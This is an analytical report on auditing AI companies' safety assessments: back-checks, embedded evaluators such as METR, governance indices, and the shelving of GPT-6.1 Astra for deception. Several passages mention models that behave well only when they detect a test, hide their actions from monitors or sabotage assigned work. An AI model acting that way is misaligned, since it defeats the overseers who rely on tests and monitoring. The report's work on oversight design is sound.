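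The argument about competitors is serious because if anyone can already download a model that helps to build a weapon, a second such model adds less danger than the first did. What rivals have released is then part of the evidence (E), and a standard that takes it into account is still a technical standard. But a rival's release also makes leadership more eager to release its own model (L). Because the same event changes both E and L, outsiders find it hard to tell which one influenced the company's decision. Rating agencies could have given the same defence, since a bank they turned away would have got its AAA rating from another agency.

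Two tests help distinguish a principled use of the argument from a convenient one. A company that relaxes its rules only because of rivals should tighten them again when rivals do. It should also be able to name, for each model and danger, the competing product that already makes the harm possible. A general claim that others are racing ahead is not enough, because it could justify almost anything. If OpenAI keeps its promise to acknowledge each adjustment, others will have a public list of cases to check.

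Matching rivals can lower standards across the whole industry even if every company is sincere. If each company moves most of the way towards the most lenient company's standard, as S&P moved towards Moody's, and then starts from its relaxed rule for the next model, they all end up near that standard. OpenAI's condition that it must stay stricter than the rival would slow this but not prevent it.

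In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that these offers would take effect only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. They also don't specify what would start or end a pause, or who would decide. A promise with conditions like these is very unlikely to require a company to do something its leadership doesn't want, so keeping it will reveal little about the company.

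Companies may act more strictly than they have promised to. OpenAI paused in August and September 2026 without waiting for its competitors. Anthropic had already weakened its pledge when it restricted access to its Mythos system, which had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. These decisions count in the companies' favour, although both companies had strong commercial and legal reasons to avoid a disaster. The weaker pledges still matter, because a safety team that recommends a pause can no longer point to a rule that requires one.

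Only the companies have the test results needed to work out which models released since these changes would have triggered a pause under the old policies. If none would have, the changes may have been an honest effort to stop promising what the companies doubted they could deliver. The changes would look much worse if a model was already close to the old limit when its company rewrote the rule.

### What the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows

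OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after the model showed more deception and did badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

The company had a finished product and its competitors were releasing theirs, but it gave up the launch because of test results. This is strong evidence that the safety team's work influences decisions only if leadership wanted to release the model, and there are reasons to doubt that. The decision followed a summer of incidents and came within days of the three dismissals and Robinson's resignation. Another failure would have badly damaged the company, and it was convenient for leadership to be seen as cautious.

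The earlier example with invented percentages (90% for a team acting on the standard, 20% for a loyal one) can be extended to this case. Suppose a loyal team also reports a dangerous model 90% of the time if leadership wants caution. Let q be the probability that leadership already wanted caution. An unfavourable verdict then multiplies the odds that the team acts on the standard by

0.9 ÷ (0.9q + 0.2(1 − q)).

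| Probability that leadership already wanted caution | Even odds become |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 to 1 |

So if there is an even chance that OpenAI's leadership would have been glad to drop the model, the case should barely change our view of the team.

OpenAI's framework doesn't set thresholds for deception, so outsiders can't look up a score at which the company would have had to hold the model back. Holding it back may have gone beyond what the framework required, which would be to OpenAI's credit. But the company could use the same discretion to release the next model.

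A poor result on alignment tests may also have made the model less valuable, because businesses don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore be a case in which risk and low revenue coincide. As with the 20 models, such a case can't show whether a team bases its verdicts on evidence or on revenue.

Leadership makes the final decision at OpenAI, so the shelving is better evidence about leadership than about the team. We can reasonably conclude that in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI's executives were willing to give up a launch when the tests went badly. A company interested only in speed would have released the model. The shelving doesn't show whether the team would have reported the same results to executives who were determined to launch.

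Some internal documents could help answer this question. If the team gave its verdict while the sales staff were still preparing the launch, leadership probably wanted a release, and q is low. If executives were already discussing a cancellation before the tests were complete, q is high. Earlier models' scores on the same tests would also help. If OpenAI released a model with similar results in the spring, before the incidents, something other than the evidence must have changed its decision. It may have been leadership's wishes, or a stricter standard that OpenAI adopted after learning from its mistakes. The date OpenAI wrote that standard down would help show which.

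### Records a company would have to disclose

System cards contain some of the scores and the final verdict. They don't contain enough for any of these checks. An assessor would need the following for each model:

| Record | Why an assessor needs it |
|---|---|
| The rule in force, including the inputs and settings used in practice | To work out what the standard required, and whether the company followed what it published |
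| The test plan, written before testing, and a list of tests the team dropped | To find out whether a launch date reduced the evidence |
| All scores, with dates | To find departures from the threshold and rules changed after a result |
| Leadership's planned launch date and revenue forecast, from before the tests | To estimate what leadership wanted |
| The safety team's own verdict, separate from the final decision | To tell a compliant team from one that leadership overruled |
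| Written reasons for each departure from the threshold | To check whether those reasons explain the pattern, as Griffin and Tang did |
| Later corrections and incidents | To find out whether the departures were mistakes |

The dates are the easiest part to falsify, even unintentionally, because once people know a result, they remember having expected it. A company could avoid this by giving an outside evaluator a copy of the rule, the test plan and the forecast before testing starts. The evaluator wouldn't need to publish anything or agree with the plan.

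The records must include models that the company held back, changed or abandoned. The rating studies contain only CDOs that came to market, and the drug studies leave out drugs that the FDA rejected. Researchers could accept these gaps because they had hundreds of approvals to compare. An AI company has so few models that leaving out the shelved ones would remove the cases in which its safety team may have had the most influence. For the same reason, the records should include the first scores of any model that developers changed after an early warning.

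Companies will not publish all of this. Revenue forecasts would interest competitors, and detailed results on weapons or hacking could help attackers. But an assessor bound by confidentiality could do the calculations and publish only the totals, such as how many verdicts departed from the threshold, in which direction, and how many of the models involved later needed correction. The technical access in OpenAI's November agreements with outside evaluators would not be enough, because the assessor would also need the launch plans and revenue forecasts, business documents that model evaluators do not usually ask for.

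## Having a second team repeat the assessment

A reviewer can use a company's records to spot a verdict that doesn't follow from the test scores, but not a score that was wrong to begin with. If a tester used weak settings and a model completed 6 of 20 attacks instead of 12, the records will still be consistent. The most direct way to find the error is to have someone with no stake in the result test the model again. This repeat test, used to measure the error in the original assessment, is called a back-check.

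### How a back-check works

Someone outside the safety team draws the cases at random, because the team could choose its best work and a critic could choose its worst. A case can be any one of the hundreds of smaller judgments behind the verdict on a model, such as whether the model really completed an attack or whether a transcript shows deception, so even a company with three major models a year has plenty of cases.

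The second team should not know the original verdict, which could sway its own. Ideally, it shouldn't know the launch date either. It then assesses the same version of the model under the same conditions, and for each case an analyst calculates

gap = second team's score − safety team's score,

where a higher score means a more dangerous model. The spread of the gaps indicates how noisy the assessments are, and their average indicates whether the safety team leans in one direction. Random errors roughly cancel out in the average, while a lean towards release makes it positive.

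Suppose a safety team has graded 400 attempted attacks as successes or failures, and a second team regrades 80 of them. The second team changes 12 grades, 10 of them from failure to success. If errors were equally likely in both directions, at least 10 of the 12 changes would be from failure to success about once in 52 times. The net change is 8 more successes in 80 attempts, or 10 percentage points, which could easily change a verdict near the threshold.

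A one-sided gap still isn't proof of loyalty, since a faulty testing tool can also make scores too low. It would do so even for models that leadership was in no hurry to release, so an analyst can separate the two causes:

effect of leadership's wish = average gap when leadership wanted release − average gap when it had no preference.

If these averages are 12 and 8 points, the tool could account for 8 points and leadership's wishes for the other 4, provided the two groups of models are otherwise similar.

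If the second team uses the same faulty tool as the safety team, both will reach the same wrong result, and comparing their results will not reveal the error. For example, a model that detects a test and behaves well during it could pass both assessments. The second team should therefore repeat some cases with the safety team's tools, to isolate differences in judgment, and others with its own.

Back-checks can also change how testers work, if the testers know that one may happen but not when. The best evidence for this comes from factories in western India.

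### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for factories with high pollution potential. The factories hired and paid the auditors themselves. The safeguards were strict on paper. Dishonest auditors could lose their certification, and no auditor could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when an honest one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, and the price alone suggested that some auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

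Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it and left the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
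- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they reported.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

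To measure accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading, divided the difference by the standard deviation of the back-checks, and averaged the results across pollutants. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in this average, so the bonus mainly rewarded auditors for avoiding readings that were consistently too high or too low.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old system without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported dust particles in chimney smoke just under the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) at 73% of these plants and above it at only 7%. The back-checks found 19% of the plants just under the limit and 59% above it.

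The auditors' readings bunched just under the legal limit, but the true readings found by the back-checks didn't. This ruled out the innocent explanation that plants were cleaning their smoke exactly as much as the law required. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who only wanted to please a client had no reason to hide good results, so some auditors were probably writing down a safe number to save the cost of measuring, which produced the same false reports as loyalty to the client.

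Under the old system, 56% of back-check readings across all pollutants were within the limit, while the share auditors had reported was about 29 percentage points higher. The new system reduced this false compliance by about 80%, but for dust, auditors still reported 39% of plants just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules. Because plants were randomly assigned to the two systems, this comparison comes close to holding the evidence fixed and changing only whom the auditor has to please. Incompetence is also a poor explanation, because a firm's skill doesn't depend on which plant it audits. A stricter comparison within firms, which also subtracts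 the back-check readings, finds a difference in the same direction, but it is not statistically significant.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. The reductions came mostly from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The average also depends on a few extreme plants, and capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations. A back-check at an AI company would probably have a similarly uneven effect, changing behaviour mainly where someone can punish a bad result and does.

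The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much the back-checks achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditor, for example, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. The bonus seems to have had its own effect, since reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing.

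AI testing also lacks an agreed instrument like the ones that measure dust. Two honest teams can disagree about what a model can do, so a company would need to know how much honest teams' results normally differ before tying anyone's pay to a gap between two teams' results.

### Two departments at one rating agency

One of the big credit rating agencies unintentionally had something close to a back-check. One department rated new CDOs and dealt with the banks that paid for the ratings. Another, called surveillance, monitored the deals afterwards. Both used the same computer model, but each worked out its own inputs. Griffin and Tang compared the two departments' inputs for 355 CDOs whose first surveillance report came within 180 days of the rating.

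The surveillance team's measure of the loans' tendency to default together was about 15% higher on average than the first team's. It was higher for 59% of the CDOs and lower for 39%, which looks like a lot of random error plus a systematic difference. That difference was clearer for loan quality, which surveillance graded at least one notch worse in 37% of CDOs and at least one notch better in 10%. Using surveillance's inputs raised the loss that a AAA slice had to withstand by 1.6 percentage points, from an average of 32.5% of the pool.

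Banks often finished buying the loans after the rating, so the pools may have changed. But the differences also appeared in CDOs whose pools were nearly complete, and in those rated before the market deteriorated in 2007.

Later downgrades give some evidence of which department was right. AAA slices later had worse downgrades where surveillance had assumed that defaults were more closely linked than the other department had. Each extra unit of difference on the agency's scale roughly doubled the odds of a worse downgrade, but the average difference was only 0.12 units, which corresponds to odds about 9% higher. Surveillance's lower grades for the loans did not predict downgrades, so the evidence that surveillance was more accurate covers only one of the two inputs.

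Greater resources probably don't explain the surveillance team's better record, since people in the industry generally believed that the new-issue analysts had higher pay and more staff. In an earlier draft, Griffin and Tang considered whether the surveillance team had learned more by seeing more deals, but it wasn't clear why it wouldn't have shared that knowledge with the new-issue analysts. They thought it more likely that the surveillance analysts had fewer conflicts of interest.

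The comparison was neither random nor blind. Surveillance analysts could see the original rating and may have felt some pressure to confirm it, in which case the real gap was larger. By surveillance's numbers, about 20% of the CDOs had at least one AAA slice that failed the agency's own test for that grade, but the agency doesn't seem to have acted on surveillance's findings. A company can therefore ignore an internal second assessment even when it is more accurate than the first.

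### An internal auditor who orders the repeat

At an AI company, internal audit is the obvious department to organise a back-check, because it reports to the board and takes no part in building models. No frontier developer appeared to have an internal audit department when Schuett proposed the idea. In his description, the head of audit tells the board how far to trust the risk officer's report on the size of the risks. Auditors could sit in on discussions of test results and challenge biased interpretations. They could also check how well the tests generalise by trying to predict later results from early ones.

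Few people know both auditing and AI, so internal auditors would struggle to repeat a difficult test themselves. But they could select the cases, seal the original verdicts and hire specialists to do the testing.

Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff the department. An in-house team keeps secrets inside the company, but outsiders may doubt its independence. Auditors recruited from the safety team may have to check controls they designed, unless they first wait out a cooling-off period. An outside firm looks more independent, but it has to receive more sensitive data and may want to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues prefer a head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists and can keep the most sensitive material from them. A company can outsource the work before it has built its own team. The British bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced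 audit function in 2018 and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

Finishing a back-check quickly is harder. Most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year, and an AI company that releases a major model every 110 days would release three in that time. Gomez and colleagues suggest short reviews of six to eight weeks for urgent matters. Even these would take between a third and a half of the interval between models, so many back-checks would finish after the launch. A late back-check can't stop a release, but it still measures the safety team's error, and testers who expect to be checked have a reason to be careful.

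### What METR has reviewed so far

METR, an outside evaluator, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. For a pilot in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. In March 2026 it reviewed the unredacted text of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the work people gave it, and publicly assessed whether the redactions were reasonable (METR, 2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that the company had removed from the public version.

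These reviews can catch a weak argument or an unjustified redaction, but they aren't back-checks, because METR started from Anthropic's conclusion and much of the evidence came from the people under review. Gomez and colleagues note that the 2025 review relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to detailed assumptions rather than direct inspection of the underlying evidence. METR's own measurements of how long a task Claude models can complete, made for other purposes, are closer to an independent repeat.

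*Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work with AI companies as informal pilots, for which the companies provided some non-public access and computing credits. After METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, METR staff member Sato listed what METR had redacted, including details of a checklist and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning. He wrote that none of the redactions affected the conclusions, and that a review before publication was reasonable for a document "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

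### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

Outside evaluators used to receive a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing this late could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Such testing also misses risks that depend on a company's procedures, such as gaps in its monitoring of model use. Evaluators therefore need about the same access as employees.

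Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators use this access to test the developer's specific safety claims. If a developer claims to monitor all internal use, for example, evaluators can look for unmonitored use. This could work much like a back-check, as long as the evaluators choose which claims to test. Apollo, which would itself do such evaluations, warns that they may achieve little if the findings barely affect the developer's decisions.

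In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR may publicly object to them without revealing the redacted content.

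METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three levels, and it can publish without Anthropic's approval. Evaluators at the middle level can too, but they receive less information. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

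Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. He is right if the six try to read everything. Random sampling makes the task easier, because an estimate's precision depends mostly on how many cases the evaluators check and very little on how many the company has. But sampling often misses rare faults. If one judgment in 100 is badly wrong, a random sample of 80 will miss every such case about 45% of the time.

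A blind repeat is also harder to do inside the company, because people who share an office with the safety team will hear its opinion of a model and probably the launch date. The embedded staff could draw the cases and have colleagues elsewhere assess them without knowing the original verdict. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR already keeps the embedded staff's work from its other researchers, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. That separation protects Anthropic's secrets, but METR could use a similar one to keep verdicts and launch dates from whoever repeats the tests.

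According to thezvi, OpenAI says its 16 November agreements with four outside organisations are a first phase of embedded assessments and meet its commitments under a White House accord.

### A voluntary accord and a legal duty

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the six companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, so a company can meet the pledge with either. An auditor normally checks a company against a standard, whereas an evaluator may only have run one kind of test on one model. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that picks an undemanding partner breaks no law.

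Illinois has gone further and made audits a legal duty in SB 315, the act that also contains its whistleblower rules. Gujarat also required audits, and a plant that didn't file one faced closure, but the reports were still largely false. If developers can choose their own auditors and pay them directly, a legal duty recreates the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

### Who chooses, who pays, what they see and what they publish

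A second team can also be loyal to the company that gives it access, or to someone else. The table compares the back-checkers in Gujarat with METR's position at Anthropic and with an internal audit department of the kind Schuett proposes.

| Question | Gujarat back-checkers | METR at Anthropic | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the team? | The researchers | Anthropic | The board, if it appoints the head of audit |
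| Who pays? | The researchers | Anthropic's criteria rule out financial dependence on the company | The company |
| What may it see? | The same pollutants at the same places as the auditor | Most of what Anthropic's risk assessors see | In principle, everything |
| What may it publish? | The full study; the regulator got only summaries | Its conclusions, with narrow redactions | Nothing; it reports to the board |

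The weakest point at the AI companies is how evaluators are chosen. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own, which experts quoted by Reuters consider a threat to independence. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be. The companies could agree on a list of qualified evaluators and assign them by lottery. The lottery would be small, since only a handful of organisations are qualified, but a reputation for leniency would no longer help an evaluator get chosen.

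METR has less financial reason to please the companies it reviews than the auditors in Gujarat had. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need those companies' fees. But an evaluator whose donors expect alarming findings could overstate the risks. METR also depends on AI companies for the access it needs to do this work. If every developer paid into a common pool in proportion to its revenue, evaluators would depend less on fees from the companies they review, but they would still need those companies to give them access.

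If the second team sees less than the safety team did, a gap between their scores may only reflect the missing evidence. Companies have reason to be cautious about sharing evidence, because some evaluators work for several competitors and any of them can be hacked. METR reported two security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. In the other, attackers probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. According to Clubic, Anthropic says it generally tries to share even details of model architecture when the stakes justify it, after an internal check. The company could let the second team work on its premises with exactly the files the safety team used.

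Control over publication can bias the public record even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews, five of them find serious problems, and it approves only the other five for publication. Readers then see five reassuring reports. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open during the talks. A company could keep the technical details secret and still commit in advance to publishing how many cases the second team drew, how many it completed, and the average gap.

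Repeating the assessment doesn't help when both teams make the same mistake. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which whoever commissions the monitoring secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. An AI company could do this by training a model to have a known dangerous ability or hidden fault and placing it among the cases, so that both teams assess at least one case with a known answer. Missing the planted fault would be a clear failure, but a team that catches it could still miss natural faults, which may be harder to find.

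## How far the measures predict that controls will work

A back-check shows how accurate a safety team's assessments have been. Boards and regulators also want to predict whether the company's controls will stop the next failure, using something they can observe, such as a reporting line or a staff survey.

The reliability of a control is the probability that it catches or prevents the failure it exists to stop. A simple way to express how well an indicator predicts reliability is

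predictive value = P(control works | good score) − P(control works | bad score).

To estimate this difference, a researcher has to record the score before the outcome, because anyone who knows that a company had a disaster will find signs of bad governance in its files. Whoever judges whether the control worked shouldn't know the score. The researcher should count only the occasions when the control had something to catch, because the others don't test it. The difference should also reappear at other companies.

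The Risk Management Index for banks met some of these conditions, since its scores came from before the crisis. But a fall in a bank's share price is only indirect evidence of whether a particular control worked.

An indicator can predict reliability without causing it. An insurer can still use such an indicator to set a premium, but a legislator who wants to make every company adopt it needs evidence that adopting it improves control. The study of banks that were legally required to appoint risk officers shows how easily that evidence can be missing.

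### Which failures to count

| Outcome | What it measures | What distorts the count |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard that testers missed and someone found later | The accuracy of testing | How hard others look, and whether better tools have since appeared |
| A safeguard that fails | The strength of the protection | How many people attack it |
| A decision that the company reverses | Errors the company admits | Willingness to admit them |
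| A serious incident | Actual harm | Luck, the amount of use and disclosure |

Serious incidents matter most but are the least useful for statistics, because they are rare and depend heavily on chance. If two companies release equally dangerous models, a criminal may happen to use only one of the models.

Reversed decisions are hard to interpret. A company that withdraws a model after finding a fault has made a mistake but also corrected it, while a company that never reverses a decision may be either accurate or stubborn. An observer who penalises reversals gives companies a reason to leave their mistakes in place.

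Missed hazards are probably the best place to start. They occur more often than disasters and relate directly to the team's work. The measure is

miss rate = hazards found later ÷ (hazards caught in testing + hazards found later).

A team that caught 18 hazards and missed 2 has a miss rate of 10%. Calculating that rate requires both counts, so the company has to keep a record of what its tests caught. Analysts also need to separate hazards the testers could have found from those that appeared only when users combined the model with new tools.

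### Ten releases without a failure

Suppose a company has released ten models and none has caused a serious failure. If each release has the same probability p of failing, independently of the others, the chance of ten successes in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this record at 95% confidence solves

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.26.

So the true failure rate could be as high as about 26%. To bring that upper limit down to 1%, the company would need 299 releases without a failure. At one major model every 110 days, that would take 90 years.

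Even 26% is too optimistic if most of the models were harmless. If only three of the ten could have caused a serious failure, the controls have been tested only three times, and by the same calculation they could fail up to 63% of the time. The assumption of a constant failure rate is also doubtful, because each new model is usually more capable than the last and may defeat safeguards that worked on weaker ones.

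Pooling nine companies with ten clean releases each would reduce the upper limit on the failure rate to about 3%, but this limit applies to the group's average and doesn't show which company is safer. A study would need roughly 200 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that an indicator separates companies with a 10% failure rate from those with a 20% rate.

### Why the better company can look worse

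As with corporate fraud, outsiders can count only the failures that come to light. If two companies disclose every failure they detect, one that detects 80% of its 10 failures reports 8, while one that detects 20% of its 20 failures reports 4. Researchers who used these reports to measure failure would wrongly conclude that better monitoring predicts more failures.

Estimating the share detected can correct this. One method uses two searches that work independently of each other, such as the company's own monitors and an outside evaluator. If they find n₁ and n₂ failures and have m in common, then

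estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

Suppose the outside evaluator finds half of the failures at each company. At the first company it finds 5, about 4 of which are among the 8 the company found itself, so the estimated total is 8 × 5 ÷ 4 = 10. At the second it finds 10, about 2 of which are among the company's own 4, so the estimated total is 4 × 10 ÷ 2 = 20, and the estimates now rank the two companies correctly.

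The method underestimates the total if both searches find the same easy cases and miss the same hard ones, which is quite likely when a capable model hides what it is doing. Planted faults can be used to estimate the share detected separately.

### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 Index uses 37 indicators in six areas. The area called governance and accountability has four:

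- whether the company's legal structure includes enforceable commitments that put safety before profit
- how much of its whistleblowing system is public
- how good the whistleblowing policy is
- whether staff seem able to report safety concerns without harm to themselves, judging by past cases and leaders' behaviour

Three of the four indicators in the governance grade concern whistleblowing. The grade therefore mainly measures whether bad news can get out, and gives little evidence of whether a safety team's verdict changes with what leadership wants. A separate area, on safety frameworks, includes a risk governance indicator, which covers who is responsible for each risk and whether anyone independent oversees the work.

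The institute collected evidence from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Its outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew, using absolute standards with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades. In governance, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. The other four failed.

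Experts who choose the weights can ignore a well-written policy that a company has plainly broken, which a checklist can't do. But the grades then depend on who is on the panel. In the previous edition, from December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a C+ for governance. Six experts served on both that panel and the current one, two left and one joined. If four people graded governance, replacing one with someone who grades a full letter lower would reduce the average by 0.25 points, almost the difference between a C+ and a C. So a small change in grade may reflect a change in the panel more than a change in the company.

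Averages can also hide a specific weakness. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B− between the two editions, even though a reviewer wrote in July that the company's retreat from its pledge to pause had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The reviewers also considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed, and readers can't tell from the grade alone how they weighed that detail against the retreat.

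The institute admits to more basic limits, which are serious for a question about loyalty. It can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It often can't tell whether a company does little or just discloses little, and it may undervalue safety culture because it focuses on what companies document.

### Why the incidents of 2026 don't settle the matter

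Anthropic and OpenAI have the two highest overall grades in the Index, and both have since disclosed that their models took harmful actions. These disclosures alone are not enough to conclude that the grades were useless.

One problem with this conclusion is that the institute never called these companies safe. The highest overall grade in its Index was a C+, and it described even the strongest performers as far from adequate, so an incident at a company with a C+ is not surprising.

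The companies also differ in how much their agents work, and so in how many chances they have to fail. A company whose agents work for 1 million hours and cause 4 incidents has a rate of 4 per million hours, while one whose agents work for 50,000 hours and cause a single incident has a rate of 20. No public source gives the hours needed to calculate these rates for the nine companies. Companies that monitor better and are more open will also report more incidents. If a company with a failing grade reports none, there may have been none, or nobody may have noticed or disclosed them.

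These points don't show that the Index is valid either. Anyone could use them to excuse any number of incidents at a company they favour, and if no outcome could count as evidence against the Index, it doesn't predict anything.

The institute identified one relevant weakness before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had indicated that outside testing was complete only after a period of broad internal use, and the reviewers recommended assessing the risks of internal use earlier. But this was one of four recommendations to OpenAI, and the attack didn't come from ordinary internal use.

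The Index could still provide a fair test, because its evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before the July attack. Researchers could keep those grades fixed, define an incident in advance, have an outside evaluator look equally hard for incidents at all nine companies, and then compare incident rates. But with only nine companies, the rank correlation between grades and incident rates would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and a moderately useful index could easily fall short of that.

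### SaferAI's ratings of written commitments

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, uses a much more explicit method. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies' frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas, which are risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. A firm commitment scores higher than a phrase such as "may consider". The study gives the supporting passage and the reasoning for every score, so readers can find exactly where they disagree.

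Of the 12 companies, Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%. OpenAI scored 33%, and the median was 18%. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that matched the best commitment made by any of the 12 on each criterion would score 75%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. These scores are for 2025 frameworks, including a policy Anthropic has since replaced. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

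| Company | Governance grade, Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Governance score, Stelling and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | 49% |
| OpenAI | C | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 11% |
| Meta | D+ | 15% |
| xAI | F | 16% |

The two measures agree about the top two companies but reverse the order of the other three, so they disagree about whether Google DeepMind or xAI is better governed. Their different dates explain part of the reversal, and so does the heavy weight the institute gives to whistleblowing. Neither organisation has shown that its scores predict failures. The measures also aren't fully independent, because the institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI.

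Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure whether a commitment exists, not whether it is any good or whether the company keeps it. A company could score well for setting thresholds that are too high to catch anything. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released its Grok 4 model without a model card. A draft of that framework also contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. The final version, published the month after the model's release, omits the thresholds, so someone who read only that version would not know that they had existed or been exceeded.

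SaferAI has a possible conflict of interest, which the study discloses, because it helped write the framework of G42, a company that came third overall and second in governance. The published reasoning makes it easier to check for favouritism, but the criteria reflect SaferAI's own view of a good framework, so a company it advised would naturally do well on them.

### Independence without competence

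Both ratings reward independent oversight. Researchers have studied internal audit departments to find out whether independence helps when the overseers aren't very good.

Ege (2013), in *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, used confidential survey answers from heads of internal audit at 617 companies. The data cover 1,398 company-years from 2000 to 2009. In 138 of these, the company's managers faced a credible allegation of intentional misconduct, such as fraud or bribery. Each department received one point for each of six features:

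- above-median experience
- an above-median share of staff with professional certificates
- above-median hours of training
- a reporting line to the board's audit committee
- not serving as a training ground for future managers
- a budget above the industry average, relative to the company's sales

Companies with higher scores had less misconduct. For a company that was average in other respects, a score one standard deviation higher (about 1.3 points) was associated with a probability of misconduct 0.5 percentage points lower, compared with a base rate of 1.6%. This held after controlling for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the outside auditor.

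Ege then combined the six features into one measure of competence and one of objectivity. Greater competence was associated with less misconduct, but objectivity had no clear relation to it. The estimates for the separate features, converted into odds, are as follows.

| Difference between departments | Difference in the odds of misconduct | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| One more year of average experience | 4% lower | No |
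| 10 percentage points more staff with certificates | 9% lower | Weakly |
| 10 more hours of training a year | 4% lower | No |
| Reports to the audit committee | 20% higher | No |
| Not a training ground for managers | 5% higher | No |
| Budget twice the industry average instead of equal to it | 25% lower | No |

Certificates were the only single feature with a statistically significant effect, and only on a lenient test that looked for an effect in the expected direction. The evidence for the overall score is stronger than for any single feature. The table's estimate for reporting to the board is uncertain enough to be compatible with a substantial benefit, so it doesn't show that such reporting causes misconduct.

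The reporting line might also show no effect because internal audit already reported to the audit committee in 87% of the company-years, which leaves few departments for comparison. The formal reporting line may also differ from the actual one. Ege quotes an audit committee member who said that his company's head of internal audit "technically" reported to the committee's chair but in reality reported to the chief executive. The dissertation warns against concluding that objectivity doesn't matter.

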